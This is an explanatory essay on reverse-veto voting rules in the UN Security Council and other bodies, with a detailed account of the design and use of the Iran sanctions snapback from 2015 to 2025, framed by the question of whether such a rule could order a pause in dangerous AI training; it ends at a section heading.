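# Reverse vetoes in international decision-making, and whether they could work for AI emergencies

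## What a reverse veto is

A reverse veto is a voting rule under which a measure takes effect, or stays in force, unless a specified vote stops it. In most international bodies, a proposal needs support to take effect, so it fails if the members cannot agree. Under a reverse veto, once a state or an official has started the procedure, the measure stands if the members cannot agree, and those who oppose it need enough votes to stop it.

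States have written reverse vetoes into the UN sanctions on Iran, the trade rulings of the World Trade Organization, the budget fines of the European Union and the inspection system for chemical weapons. Such a rule might also help in an AI emergency. If a company were training a system that some governments thought dangerous, a council that needed general agreement to order a pause might not reach it before the training finished. Under a reverse veto, the pause would go ahead unless enough governments voted against it. Whether governments would accept such a rule depends a good deal on its details, which are easiest to see by comparison with the ordinary veto in the UN Security Council.

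### How the Security Council votes

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected for two-year terms by the General Assembly, where all member states sit. Under Article 27 of the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any permanent member can therefore veto a proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, the drafters gave the five states this power because of their key roles in setting up the organisation. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*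 explains that the veto does not apply to procedural questions, which pass with nine votes from any members.

A resolution can pass without a yes vote from all five permanent members, despite the phrase "concurring votes". Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace how this practice developed. At the San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, the future permanent members gave the impression that each of them would have to vote in favour. Then in April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain, after its representative had explained that a vote against would make adoption impossible, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice, saying that a permanent member that wants to prevent a resolution "has only to cast a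 negative vote".

Under this practice, the Council has adopted resolutions with little or no support from its permanent members. In December 1973, it adopted a resolution on a Middle East conference with ten votes, all from non-permanent members. Four permanent members abstained and China took no part. In January 2020, it renewed permission for aid deliveries into Syria with France as the only permanent member in favour.

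An abstention still makes a proposal harder to pass, because it doesn't count toward the nine votes needed. Sievers and Daws note in their handbook, The Procedure of the UN Security Council, that a draft nobody vetoes can pass with six members voting against it. It cannot pass with seven against, because only eight votes are left. So a resolution fails if one permanent member votes against it, or if any seven members vote no or abstain.

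### What reversal does to the count

Under the UN Security Council's ordinary rule, one permanent member can block a proposed arms embargo by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members vote for it.

Now suppose that the Council has agreed in advance that the embargo will start in thirty days unless it adopts a resolution calling it off. Fourteen members vote to call it off, but one permanent member votes against, so the embargo starts. One state out of fifteen gets its way in both cases, but here it uses its veto to let the embargo start rather than to prevent it.

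A resolution to call off the embargo also fails if it gets fewer than nine votes. If eight members vote for it and seven abstain, the embargo starts, even though nobody has voted for the embargo. In September 2025, a resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran from returning got only four of the nine votes it needed, The Independent reported, so its opponents did not need to use a veto.

Reversal therefore keeps the veto but changes who benefits from it. A permanent member that wants action becomes very powerful, while one that wants to shield an ally or itself can no longer block action alone. It needs nine votes, with none of the other four permanent members voting against.

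### Caron's complaint

The phrase "reverse veto" predates most discussion of such designs. David Caron, an American scholar of international law, used it in 1993 for what he saw as a defect in the Security Council's existing rules. The UN Charter has no provision on how resolutions end, and Caron concluded that they do not expire on their own. Unless a resolution includes an end date or some other exit, ending it takes a second resolution, which any permanent member can veto, just as it could have vetoed the first.

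At the end of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the United States and the United Kingdom threatened to use their vetoes to keep Council measures against Iraq in place. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015), a study by an American law professor that builds on Caron's article, describes how the American veto later prevented the Council from easing the sanctions on Iraq. The veto also protected the wartime resolutions from repeal, and the United States later cited those resolutions as legal grounds for its second war against Iraq.

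Caron thought that a veto on ending measures defeats the usual justification for the veto. Defenders of the veto argue that the Council should act only when the great powers agree, since acting against the will of one of them could wreck the organisation or start a larger war. Suppose the five permanent members agree to impose sanctions, then disagree two years later about whether the sanctions have achieved their purpose. If the Council's right to act depends on agreement among the five, the sanctions should end once that agreement is gone. Instead, a single permanent member can keep them in force, in the name of the whole United Nations, for as long as it likes.

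Galbraith observes that, in practice, the reverse veto also makes members wary of letting a resolution through, because they know they may be unable to undo it.

Caron's remedy left the ordinary veto alone. He thought it would be hard to make resolutions easier to pass, but that the Council could make them easier to end by writing into each one "a modified voting procedure for future use in terminating the action taken". Under his proposal, a supermajority of the Council could end the measures and no permanent member could block it, which would have given the ten elected members a real say in the decision. He tried the idea on a lawyer at the UN mission of one of the permanent members. As Galbraith retells it in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, the reaction was "quick and dismissive". This is understandable, since the remedy would have taken from the five permanent members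 their valuable power to block the end of measures, and each could have vetoed any resolution that contained it.

Caron and Galbraith both consider such modified exits lawful. Dan Sarooshi, another international lawyer, gives a reason to doubt this. He says the permanent members always meant to keep a veto over the decision that a threat to peace has ended, so the Council cannot delegate that decision. Galbraith answers that ending an extraordinary measure is a more modest power than starting one, and that the Council should be freer to delegate it. I find no flaw in this argument, but it applies only to ending measures.

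 A trigger that imposes a new restriction, or brings back an old one, needs a stronger defence.

### The same words for a deliberate rule

In 2015 the Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran and contained the "snapback", under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* that some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". Sedehi (2026) wrote in *UN Sanctions on Iran* that the mechanism "was designed in a way to provide a reverse veto". But Galbraith, who uses the phrase as Caron did, had presented the same mechanism as a way around the reverse veto.

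Both descriptions are correct. Galbraith starts from Iran's sanctions relief. Under the usual rule, a single permanent member could have kept that relief in place for good, and the snapback took this power away. Sedehi starts from the sanctions, which would return unless a vote stopped them, so any permanent member could bring them back by casting a veto.

In both Caron's problem and the newer design, a measure continues because one state can defeat the vote to stop it. Caron's version is an unintended result of a gap in the Charter and affects every resolution that has no provision for ending it, whereas states agree to the newer version deliberately, for a particular measure. It is clearer to call Caron's problem a "veto on termination" and to keep "reverse veto" for the rule that states adopt on purpose. Caron's own remedy was a reverse veto in this sense, because measures would have continued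 unless a supermajority voted to end them.

The Council cannot force such a rule on a permanent member. Sievers and Daws point out that Resolution 2231 could itself have been vetoed, and that any later resolution copying the snapback almost certainly could be too. The five permanent members have to give up their ordinary veto before they know whose interests the rule will hurt.

### The parts of the design

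Six questions are enough to describe any reverse veto:

- Who holds the trigger, meaning the act that starts the procedure?
- What standard must the holder meet?
- How long does the clock run before the measure takes effect?
- What does the stop vote require?
- What is the default, if the deadline passes without a successful stop vote?
- How long does the default last?

Galbraith devised the questions about holder, standard and delay for what she calls trigger terminations, clauses that let someone other than the Council end a resolution. The holder could be one state, two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council, the UN Secretary-General or another international organisation. The standard could range from complete discretion to a list of exact requirements, and the delay from nothing to years.

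Two older resolutions are at the cautious end of the range. In 1999 the Council decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him. In 1995 it decided that sanctions in the former Yugoslavia would end a fixed period after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords. In both cases, an international official triggered the end of sanctions by reporting a fact that anyone could check.

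Galbraith argues that one has to judge the holder of a reverse veto together with the standard for using it. A Secretary-General has some incentive to act responsibly, and a majority of the Council has to persuade governments with different interests. A single state faces neither restraint, so it should have to meet a stricter standard. The length of the delay has to be weighed along with these. She estimates that a Secretary-General with wide discretion and a one-week delay might be about as likely to end a measure as two permanent members with a fairly specific standard and a two-month delay, and governments might well regard the Secretary-General's trigger as more legitimate.

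A delay before a reverse veto takes effect gives people a reason to hurry the activity it will soon forbid. Galbraith imagines a trigger that ends an authorisation to use force sixty days after somebody activates it. The states doing the fighting might escalate sharply to reach their goals before the sixty days are up.

The questions about the default matter just as much. A government might accept a one-month default even from a rival. But if the default lasts until the Council passes an ordinary resolution against it, a state that agrees to the reverse veto may not realize it is also agreeing to a veto on termination. That brings back Caron's problem, because one permanent member can then keep the measure in place indefinitely.

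### How hard it is to stop a measure

The trigger's power depends on the vote required to stop the measure. If stopping it takes an ordinary Council resolution, a permanent member can veto that resolution. Any one of the five can therefore impose the measure over the objections of every other member, while an elected member needs six others to withhold their votes too.

A supermajority rule without a veto spreads the power more evenly. If stopping a measure requires three quarters of a fifteen-member body, it takes twelve votes, so any four states can keep the measure in place, but no state can do so alone, however powerful.

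A proposal is hardest to block under "negative consensus", where it is adopted unless every member agrees to reject it. The state that asked for the measure is normally a member, so blocking it would normally require that state to vote against its own request. Sievers and Daws report that some of the Council's sanctions committees, which ordinarily decide by consensus, have occasionally used negative consensus to avoid paralysis.

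The table applies these rules to a body of fifteen, together with two procedures that people can easily confuse with a reverse veto.

| Rule | What stops the measure | Fewest members who can keep it alive |
|---|---|---|
| Stop vote by ordinary Council resolution | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any seven members |
| Stop vote by three quarters, no veto | Twelve votes | Any four |
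| Stop vote by unanimity | Fifteen votes | Any one |
| Silence procedure | One objection | All fifteen |
| Sunset clause | The arrival of the end date | Nine, with no permanent member against renewal |

### Silence procedures and sunset clauses

In a silence procedure, the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes if nobody objects in time. Inaction leads to adoption, as in a reverse veto, but a single objection stops the proposal. Every member therefore has a veto, including members that would have none in an ordinary vote.

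In March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic had restricted meetings, the UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/544* (2020) allowed its president to circulate draft decisions for at least 72 hours and treat them as adopted if no member state objected. In June the president circulated a draft that would have let the Assembly vote without meeting in person. The United Nations' *Letter to Member States for 19 June on COVID19 Silence Procedure* (2020) reported an objection, and the draft failed because the Assembly had no way to outvote it.

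The committee that oversees the UN sanctions on Iran has a similar rule. Its chair proposes a decision, which stands if no member objects within ten days. Sedehi points out that Russia or China can therefore block anything the committee tries to do. So a measure can come into force under a reverse veto but still depend for its daily administration on a body in which any member can block decisions.

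A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless the members renew it. The Council put a one-year limit on certain sanctions in a 2001 resolution concerning Liberia, and in May 2024 it renewed its mission in Iraq for a final nineteen months, as Security Council Report's *June 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) records. A sunset clause is the simplest way to avoid a veto on termination, since ending the measure requires no vote. The drawback is that at every renewal, one permanent member can use the ordinary veto to end a measure that the other fourteen members still want.

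Galbraith compares sunset clauses with triggers and finds the sunset clause more certain, because everyone knows the date, but more rigid, because nobody can bring it forward if things go wrong. A holder who meets the standard can use a trigger at any time. Resolution 2231 had both a trigger (the snapback) and a sunset clause (an expiry date ten years out). States can also attach a sunset clause to the default itself, so that a deadlock puts a measure in place, but the measure expires after a few weeks or months if the deadlock continues.

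## The Iran sanctions snapback: how it was designed

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions that put sanctions on Iran and ordered it to stop enriching uranium, which produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for a bomb. On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Under it, Iran would keep a much smaller nuclear programme, open to inspectors, and the Council would lift its sanctions. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Council that Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

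Iran could undo its half of this bargain whenever it chose by switching centrifuges back on, but the Council would need a new resolution to restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could veto it. The Moscow Times (2015) reported two months before the deal that this veto risk was one of the most important issues for Western governments. Russia and China had recently vetoed several resolutions on Syria, and Power said that Washington wanted a way of restoring sanctions "that doesn't require Russian and Chinese support".

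### What the resolution provided

The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously on 20 July 2015. Under paragraph 7(a), seven earlier resolutions would end once the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had completed a list of agreed steps. The agency reported this in January 2016.

Under paragraph 11, any state in the agreement could then notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance of commitments". The Council had thirty days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member put forward such a draft within ten days, the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among members, had to submit one.

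That wording meant that any permanent member who wanted the sanctions back could restore them by vetoing the draft. Under paragraph 12, if the Council did not adopt the draft, six of the seven old resolutions would apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decided otherwise. Deciding otherwise would take another resolution, which the same member could veto. Delay would not help Iran's supporters either, because the sanctions would return if the thirty days passed without a resolution being adopted.

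Under paragraph 13, the relief could stay in place without a vote only if the complaining state told the Council within the thirty days that it had settled the issue. That state could therefore spend the month bargaining, with a known date for the sanctions to return and the power to call them off. But using the snapback would probably destroy the agreement the state was trying to enforce, because in the same paragraph the Council noted Iran's statement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

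Seven states could trigger the snapback: Iran, Germany and the five permanent members of the Security Council. The European Union could not, Galbraith points out, because the resolution refers to a participant "State". A permanent member could complain and then veto the draft resolution itself, which guaranteed that sanctions would return. Germany has no veto and usually no seat on the Council, so it could start the process but needed other countries to defeat the draft. Iran's power was only theoretical, because if it had complained about American conduct and the Council had failed to agree, the result would have been sanctions on Iran.

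The resolution also had an end date, ten years after the agreement took effect, which was 18 October 2025 according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On that day the Council would close Iran's nuclear file and the snapback would lapse. But under paragraph 9, the end date no longer applied once a state had used the snapback successfully. Sanctions restored even a week before the deadline would therefore have no end date, and any permanent member could again veto ending them.

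Paragraph 16 contained a second reverse veto, which favoured trade with Iran. States that wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear goods had to submit the proposed sale to a commission of the agreement's parties. If the commission recommended approval, the sale went ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. The United States could accept such a permissive rule because it could block a sale earlier. Kelsey Davenport, an arms control analyst, explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that each participant, including the United States, had a veto during the commission's review.

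### One complaint, day by day

Under the nuclear agreement, a state with a complaint was supposed to take it first to the Joint Commission, the body of parties that also reviewed sales. This stage could last up to 35 days, or longer if everyone agreed. The Council's 30 days brought the total to about 65 days.

Suppose that in early 2019 Britain believes Iran is enriching uranium beyond the agreed limit, and Iran denies it.

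| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Britain takes its complaint to the Joint Commission. |
| 5 April | 35 | The commission has not settled the matter. Britain notifies the Security Council, and the thirty-day clock starts. |
| 15 April | 45 | No member has put forward a draft, so the president must submit one that would keep the sanctions lifted. |
| 2 May | 62 | Fourteen members vote for the draft, including Russia and China. Britain votes against, and the draft fails. |
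| 5 May | 65 | The thirtieth day ends. At midnight GMT the six old resolutions apply again. |

The draft can be very short. Security Council Report notes that the one South Korea submitted as Council president in September 2025 had a single operative paragraph, under which the old sanctions provisions would "remain terminated".

In this example, Russia and China both vote for the relief, but no vote of theirs could save it. Only Iran and Britain can change the outcome. If Iran lets inspectors into the disputed site on 20 April, Britain can withdraw its complaint and the relief continues. Britain might not need its veto if six other members also decline to vote for the draft.

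The example assumes that Britain completes the first stage. In Resolution 2231 the Council only "encourages" the parties to use the agreement's dispute procedure, so it was debatable whether a complaint that skipped that procedure would count. Russia argued in 2025 that it would not.

### How the negotiators arrived at the clause

Laurent Fabius, France's foreign minister during the talks, gives a detailed account in IRIS's *La genèse de l'accord du 14 juillet 2015 sur le nucléaire iranien* (2016). In the autumn of 2014 the Americans proposed a "stand-alone" document. Under this plan, the Council would appear to repeal its old resolutions, while the six powers moved the sanctions into a separate paper that a new resolution would make binding on other states. French diplomats doubted that this was legally sound. France and Russia preferred a "roadmap", a single resolution that would lift the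 sanctions in stages as Iran carried out its promises. By January 2015 the Iranians wanted neither, and their president, Hassan Rouhani, was pressing for all the sanctions to be lifted at once.

A roadmap makes a snapback less necessary, because nobody has to restore sanctions that are still in force. The more relief Iran got early, the more Western governments needed a reliable way to reverse it.

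Fabius writes that the final clause came out of the talks at Lausanne, which ended on 2 April 2015. He put it to the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and the six powers then accepted it. At a hearing eight days after the deal, he told French deputies that France had proposed the snapback because it could not rely on other permanent members to withhold their vetoes (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Laurent Fabius, ministre des affaires étrangères*, 2015). He called it a legal oddity that had given many diplomats headaches. He said that sanctions relief would continue automatically unless a permanent member vetoed it. The actual text was less favourable to Iran, because relief also ended if the draft resolution to continue it got fewer than nine votes. He also said that the six had agreed among themselves to keep the snapback for five years beyond the ten that Iran had accepted.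 Resolution 2231 did not provide for those extra years, so they would have depended on a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

After Lausanne, Russia still opposed automatic snapback in public. Its UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told Bloomberg in May, "There can be no automaticity, none whatsoever," as Sherman reported in *Russia Rejects Immediate Sanctions ‘Snap-Back’ Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*.

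Lavrov has since played down Russia's part. In September 2025, as the sanctions were returning, he said that the clause followed direct talks between the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and the American secretary of state, John Kerry, according to Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov’s remarks and answers to media questions* (2025). He added that Iran agreed to it because it was sure it would never break the deal and did not imagine that the United States would. A few weeks later he called the clause a "legal trap" and said that Moscow was surprised but had "no grounds to object" because Iran had accepted the wording, according to Iran International's *Russia says Iran erred by agreeing to nuclear deal sanctions 'trap'* (2025).

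Zarif replied within days. According to The New Region's *Former Iranian FM accuses Russia of sabotaging nuclear deal* (2025), he said Kerry had first offered to suspend the UN resolutions for six months at a time, and had told him the idea was Lavrov's. In Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025), Zarif says the snapback replaced "a very bad plan" from Lavrov and the French. If those were the options, it is easy to see why he preferred the snapback. Six-month suspensions would presumably have needed renewing, and a permanent member could have blocked the renewal without accusing Iran of anything. Under the snapback, the relief continued until somebody made a complaint.

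All three men had something to gain from their versions, since Fabius was claiming credit for a success and Lavrov and Zarif were blaming each other for a failure. Fabius's account deserves the most weight because he outlined it within days of the agreement, ten years before Lavrov and Zarif quarrelled. It also overlaps with Zarif's, since both men say that France and Russia favoured the same approach to the old resolutions at an earlier stage. Lavrov's claim that Russia only observed the final decision is hard to reconcile with either account.

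### Why Russia and China accepted it

Lavrov's explanation, that Russia could hardly reject a clause that Iran had accepted, is plausible, but the sanctions already in force in 2015 probably mattered more. Galbraith notes that the six powers negotiated knowing that the United States could veto any attempt to end them. The snapback could only restore the six earlier resolutions, all of which Russia and China had let through the Council. If they had refused the clause, the sanctions might well have stayed.

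The text also made the concession easier to defend. The Council would still vote, after two rounds of talks. When it adopted the resolution, Churkin spoke of "reliable filters" for settling disagreements. In paragraph 27 the Council declared that the agreement's provisions set no precedent for any other state, and the arrangement would lapse after ten years.

China's reasons are harder to establish. Fabius mentions only that China's negotiator discussed the mechanism at Lausanne. In the United Nations summary of the meeting that adopted the resolution, the Chinese ambassador, Liu Jieyi, urges all sides to carry out the agreement even if they later disagree about it, and does not mention the snapback. China had the same interest as Russia in getting the sanctions lifted, and may have judged the snapback an acceptable concession.

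Gérard Araud, then France's ambassador in Washington, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Snapback* that the clause showed "an unprecedented flexibility from the five permanent members". This overstates the flexibility of the United States, Britain and France, which gave up the power to block sanctions they wanted to be able to restore. Russia and China gave up a veto they might have wanted to use.

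### Why an easy exit helps states agree

Galbraith regards clauses like this as a way of managing risk. A government that fears being locked into a resolution is more willing to let it pass if it can get out later. Many treaties have withdrawal clauses for the same reason. In 2015, Western governments feared being locked into sanctions relief. The snapback let them agree to the relief while keeping a veto over its continuation, which they could use by alleging a serious breach and waiting thirty days.

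The snapback reassured the other side but made the deal less valuable to Iran, even while nobody was using it. Fabius told the French deputies that no serious bank or company would take on major business in Iran if the American authorities might pursue it once the sanctions returned. In paragraph 14 the Council exempted contracts signed before a snapback, but only for activities consistent with both the old resolutions and the new one. France, Germany and Britain therefore exchanged letters with Kerry to protect their companies from heavy retaliation.

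The holder of a trigger also gains influence without using it. Anyone acting under the resolution has a reason to take the holder's complaints seriously, and the holder can press for new terms. Galbraith takes her examples from war. China and Russia thought that NATO had misused a 2011 resolution on protecting civilians in Libya, and this affected their later votes on Syria. Power did not want their Syria vetoes repeated over Iran. In her first commentary on the Iran resolution, Galbraith also suggests that if the Council's 1990 authorisation of force against Iraq had included a modified voting procedure for ending it, members would presumably have ended it before the United States relied on it in 2003.

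The looser the standard for using a trigger, the more influence its holder has. A state that needs only to believe there has been a serious breach has a great deal to bargain with, while a Secretary-General who can lift sanctions only after the Taliban hand over one particular man has very little. Galbraith nonetheless expects states to use triggers with loose standards fairly rarely, because acting alone hurts a government politically and governments tend to prefer the status quo.

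### Triggers that one state can pull

Galbraith wants the Council to use triggers more often, but she is wary of giving them to single states. Caron's supermajority would have given the elected members a say, whereas the snapback strengthened individual great powers, which she says makes it look "like an old-school political deal". She thinks the snapback was still justified because it helped make the agreement possible. She adds that even a single-state trigger will usually be fairer than a veto on termination, which a permanent member can use immediately and without meeting any standard. In most future cases, though, she would set a higher threshold.

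Galbraith gives several reasons why the least willing permanent member may not always demand its own trigger. All five members may want a measure that is hard to undo. Those pushing for a resolution may prefer no resolution to a fragile one. The United States, for instance, takes a permissive view of the law on using force, and might act without the Council's approval rather than accept an approval that one rival could cancel. But it might accept a trigger that needed a supermajority. The reluctant state may give up a trigger in exchange for some other favour, or prefer a higher threshold so that it is not the only one blamed for using the trigger.

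John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, argued in 2015 that the snapback set a precedent that others could use to defeat the veto, especially the American one. His fear seems misplaced, at least for the Security Council, because the United States could veto any resolution that copied the snapback. Sievers and Daws add that other members could not avoid that veto by calling the change procedural, since the Council has no power to amend the Charter.

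### Whether the Council may hand over this power

Galbraith defends the snapback's legality by comparing it with powers the Council already delegates. The Council has authorised states to use force, and in 1992 it left the further deployment of 3,500 UN personnel in Somalia to the Secretary-General's discretion. Those who receive such powers can stretch them in unpredictable ways, as the United States did with the 1990 authorisation on Iraq, whereas a state that holds a trigger can misuse it only by pulling it. She argues that if the broader delegations are lawful, the narrower one should be too, provided there is some protection against arbitrary use.

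The snapback is harder to justify than this suggests, because ending the relief meant putting a country back under sanctions. There is still a good defence of it, since the Council itself had written the six resolutions and voted unanimously on the conditions for their return. The complaining state could choose when to trigger that return but had no say over what the resolutions contained. This defence would not cover a trigger that let one state devise new sanctions.

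Galbraith concludes that the snapback had enough protection against arbitrary use, "though with little room to spare". "Significant non-performance" is a reasonably clear test, but a state only had to believe that Iran's conduct met it. She reads this as requiring a good-faith belief, since otherwise the condition would be meaningless. If a state plainly had no such belief, other governments could treat Resolution 2231 as still in force and refuse to reimpose the sanctions.

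The Council gave nobody the authority to rule on whether a complaint was valid, so each government would have to judge this for itself. The Council said that it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. Russia and China could still deny that anyone had properly triggered the return of the sanctions, even though they could no longer veto it.

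## The Iran snapback in use, 2020 to 2026

The lack of anyone to judge a complaint mattered as soon as the United States became the first government to try the snapback. On 20 August 2020 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, delivered identical letters to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and that month's Council president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, accusing Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement. Nearly every other member of the Council replied that the United States had lost the right to complain by leaving the agreement in May 2018.

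### The American attempt of 2020

The United States' immediate aim was to keep the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end that October, and it first tried an ordinary resolution. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020) reports that on 14 August the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. The draft failed, and Pompeo turned to the snapback six days later.

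Only a "participant State" could use the snapback, so the legal dispute was over whether the United States still was one. State Department lawyers said it was, because paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 listed the participants by name and included the United States. They argued that the Council could have limited the right to states "currently" taking part, or to states keeping their own promises, but had done neither. The Council had clearly considered limits, they added, because it wrote "participant State" to exclude the European Union. They also argued that only the Council can change its resolutions, so an American announcement about a separate, non-binding agreement could not take the United States off the list.

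In *What You Should Know about “Snapback”*, the former American ambassadors Pickering and Luers called the attempt unlawful. They quoted the White House's 2018 announcement that President Trump was "terminating" American participation. John Bolton, then national security adviser, had told reporters the same day that the United States was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) notes that by January 2020 Bolton had left office and was arguing that the United States could use the resolution after all. Pickering and Luers also argued that a state cannot drop its duties under an agreement and keep its rights. The United States had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure, and it had broken its commitments before Iran did, by reimposing sanctions.

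The American reading was more defensible than its reception suggests. The Council had defined the participants by name, and a state's later conduct does not normally change a definition. The other side's weakest objection concerned the dispute procedure, which the Council had only "encouraged" states to use. Pickering and Luers answer that the Council was encouraging states to settle their disputes through the procedure, and took for granted that they had a duty to try. That is possible but hard to infer from the wording. Their argument from good faith is much stronger. American officials had told the public, and later the International Court of Justice, that the United States had ceased to participate. The other parties had relied on this for two years, and it was late for the United States to claim it was still a participant for this one purpose.

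No court or official had to choose between these arguments, because the other members of the Council declined to treat Pompeo's letter as a complaint. Thirteen of the fifteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to the Council's president, Djani, to reject the American claim. On 25 August Russia asked him what he would do about the claim, and he said he could take no further action because the members did not agree. Niger took over the presidency in September and stood by that answer, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

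Under the resolution, the presidents' inaction should not have helped Iran, because a valid complaint would have restored the sanctions even without a vote. But the president had to submit a draft after any valid complaint, so by submitting nothing, Indonesia and Niger treated the letter as though it had no legal force. American diplomats evidently saw the danger. Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati (2020), in *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*, write that American diplomats lobbied both countries to submit a draft that the United States could veto, which some diplomats thought would lend the claim some legitimacy. On 31 August the United States vetoed an Indonesian resolution on counter-terrorism that all fourteen other members supported. Other members saw this partly as a punishment.

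Pompeo announced on 19 September that the sanctions were back, but Guterres did nothing to carry them out. CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* quotes his letter to the Council, in which he pointed out that most members did not accept that there had been a notification and that neither president had felt able to act. He concluded that he could not act as though the matter were settled. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, sets up the committees, expert panels and public lists through which sanctions operate, so his decision meant that none of these were set up to support the American claim.

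France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the Council that the American notice was "incapable of having any legal effect" (Davenport, 2020, *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*). The United States still threatened to use its own laws against anyone who sold Iran arms. Iran had promised to retaliate if the sanctions returned, but it announced no new nuclear steps. Davenport thinks the near-universal rejection of the American claim had mollified Iran. The arms embargo ended on schedule in October.

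Nobody within the UN could rule on the American claim. Gowan and colleagues observed that the International Court of Justice might have given an opinion if the Council had asked, but that this could have taken months. The snapback process lasted only thirty days, so the outcome depended on how many Council members accepted the claim. The snapback was supposed to let one permanent member prevail over the rest of the Council, but thirteen other members defeated the United States by agreeing that it had never triggered the mechanism. Such a defence depends on almost everyone joining in, including the officials who would have to implement the sanctions.

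### The European notice of 2025

Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom took the matter to the dispute procedure in January 2020 but then extended the time limit indefinitely to try to save the agreement. They kept the power to trigger snapback but did not use it for more than five years. In September 2020 Iran had nearly ten times as much enriched uranium as the agreement allowed, and by August 2025 it had more than forty times as much.

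By then, little of the nuclear deal remained. In June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was breaking its inspection obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The snapback would lapse on 18 October, and Security Council Report explains that the three European governments wanted to finish the process before Russia took over the Council presidency at the start of that month. This was a sensible precaution, because Indonesia and Niger had stalled a snapback in 2020 by taking no action while they held the presidency.

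The Europeans gave notice on 28 August. In their letter, they cited Iran's stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, its thousands of advanced centrifuges and the loss of monitoring. Several hundred kilograms of the uranium had reached 60% purity, close to the roughly 90% that a weapon needs, and nobody could say where that material was. The Europeans had earlier offered Iran a six-month extension of Resolution 2231 if it let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They said they would keep negotiating on this offer through the thirty days.

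The deadline led to some progress. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran signed an agreement with the agency on how inspections might resume. However, the agreement set no dates for Iran to meet, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the thirty days ran out. The European ministers spoke to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, on 17 September but made no further progress. South Korea, which held the presidency and had put forward the required draft on 8 September, then scheduled the vote.

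On 19 September 2025 the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported the draft, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and six elected members (Slovenia, Greece, Denmark, Somalia, Sierra Leone and Panama) voted against it, while South Korea and Guyana abstained. Security Council Report had expected the United States to veto the draft if it reached nine votes in favour. That veto would have let the United States, as a permanent member, complete a procedure it had been unable to start in 2020.

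Russia and China had another draft ready, which would have extended Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), Russia circulated the first version on 24 August, four days before the European notice. That version would have barred the Council from any substantive discussion of the nuclear agreement during the extension. Russia and China removed the clause after Western members objected that it would prevent anyone from using the snapback. The revised draft would have extended the resolution without requiring concessions from Iran.

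The Council voted on the postponement on 26 September, and every member voted as it had a week earlier, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining. Sierra Leone's delegate wanted "concrete and timebound steps" from Iran, and Slovenia's wanted precise conditions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Postponing the sanctions was as hard as stopping them altogether, because a postponement required an ordinary resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed even if the draft had won more support.

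The old resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. It was still evening in New York, so some accounts give the date as the 27th and others as the 28th.

### Whether the notice was valid

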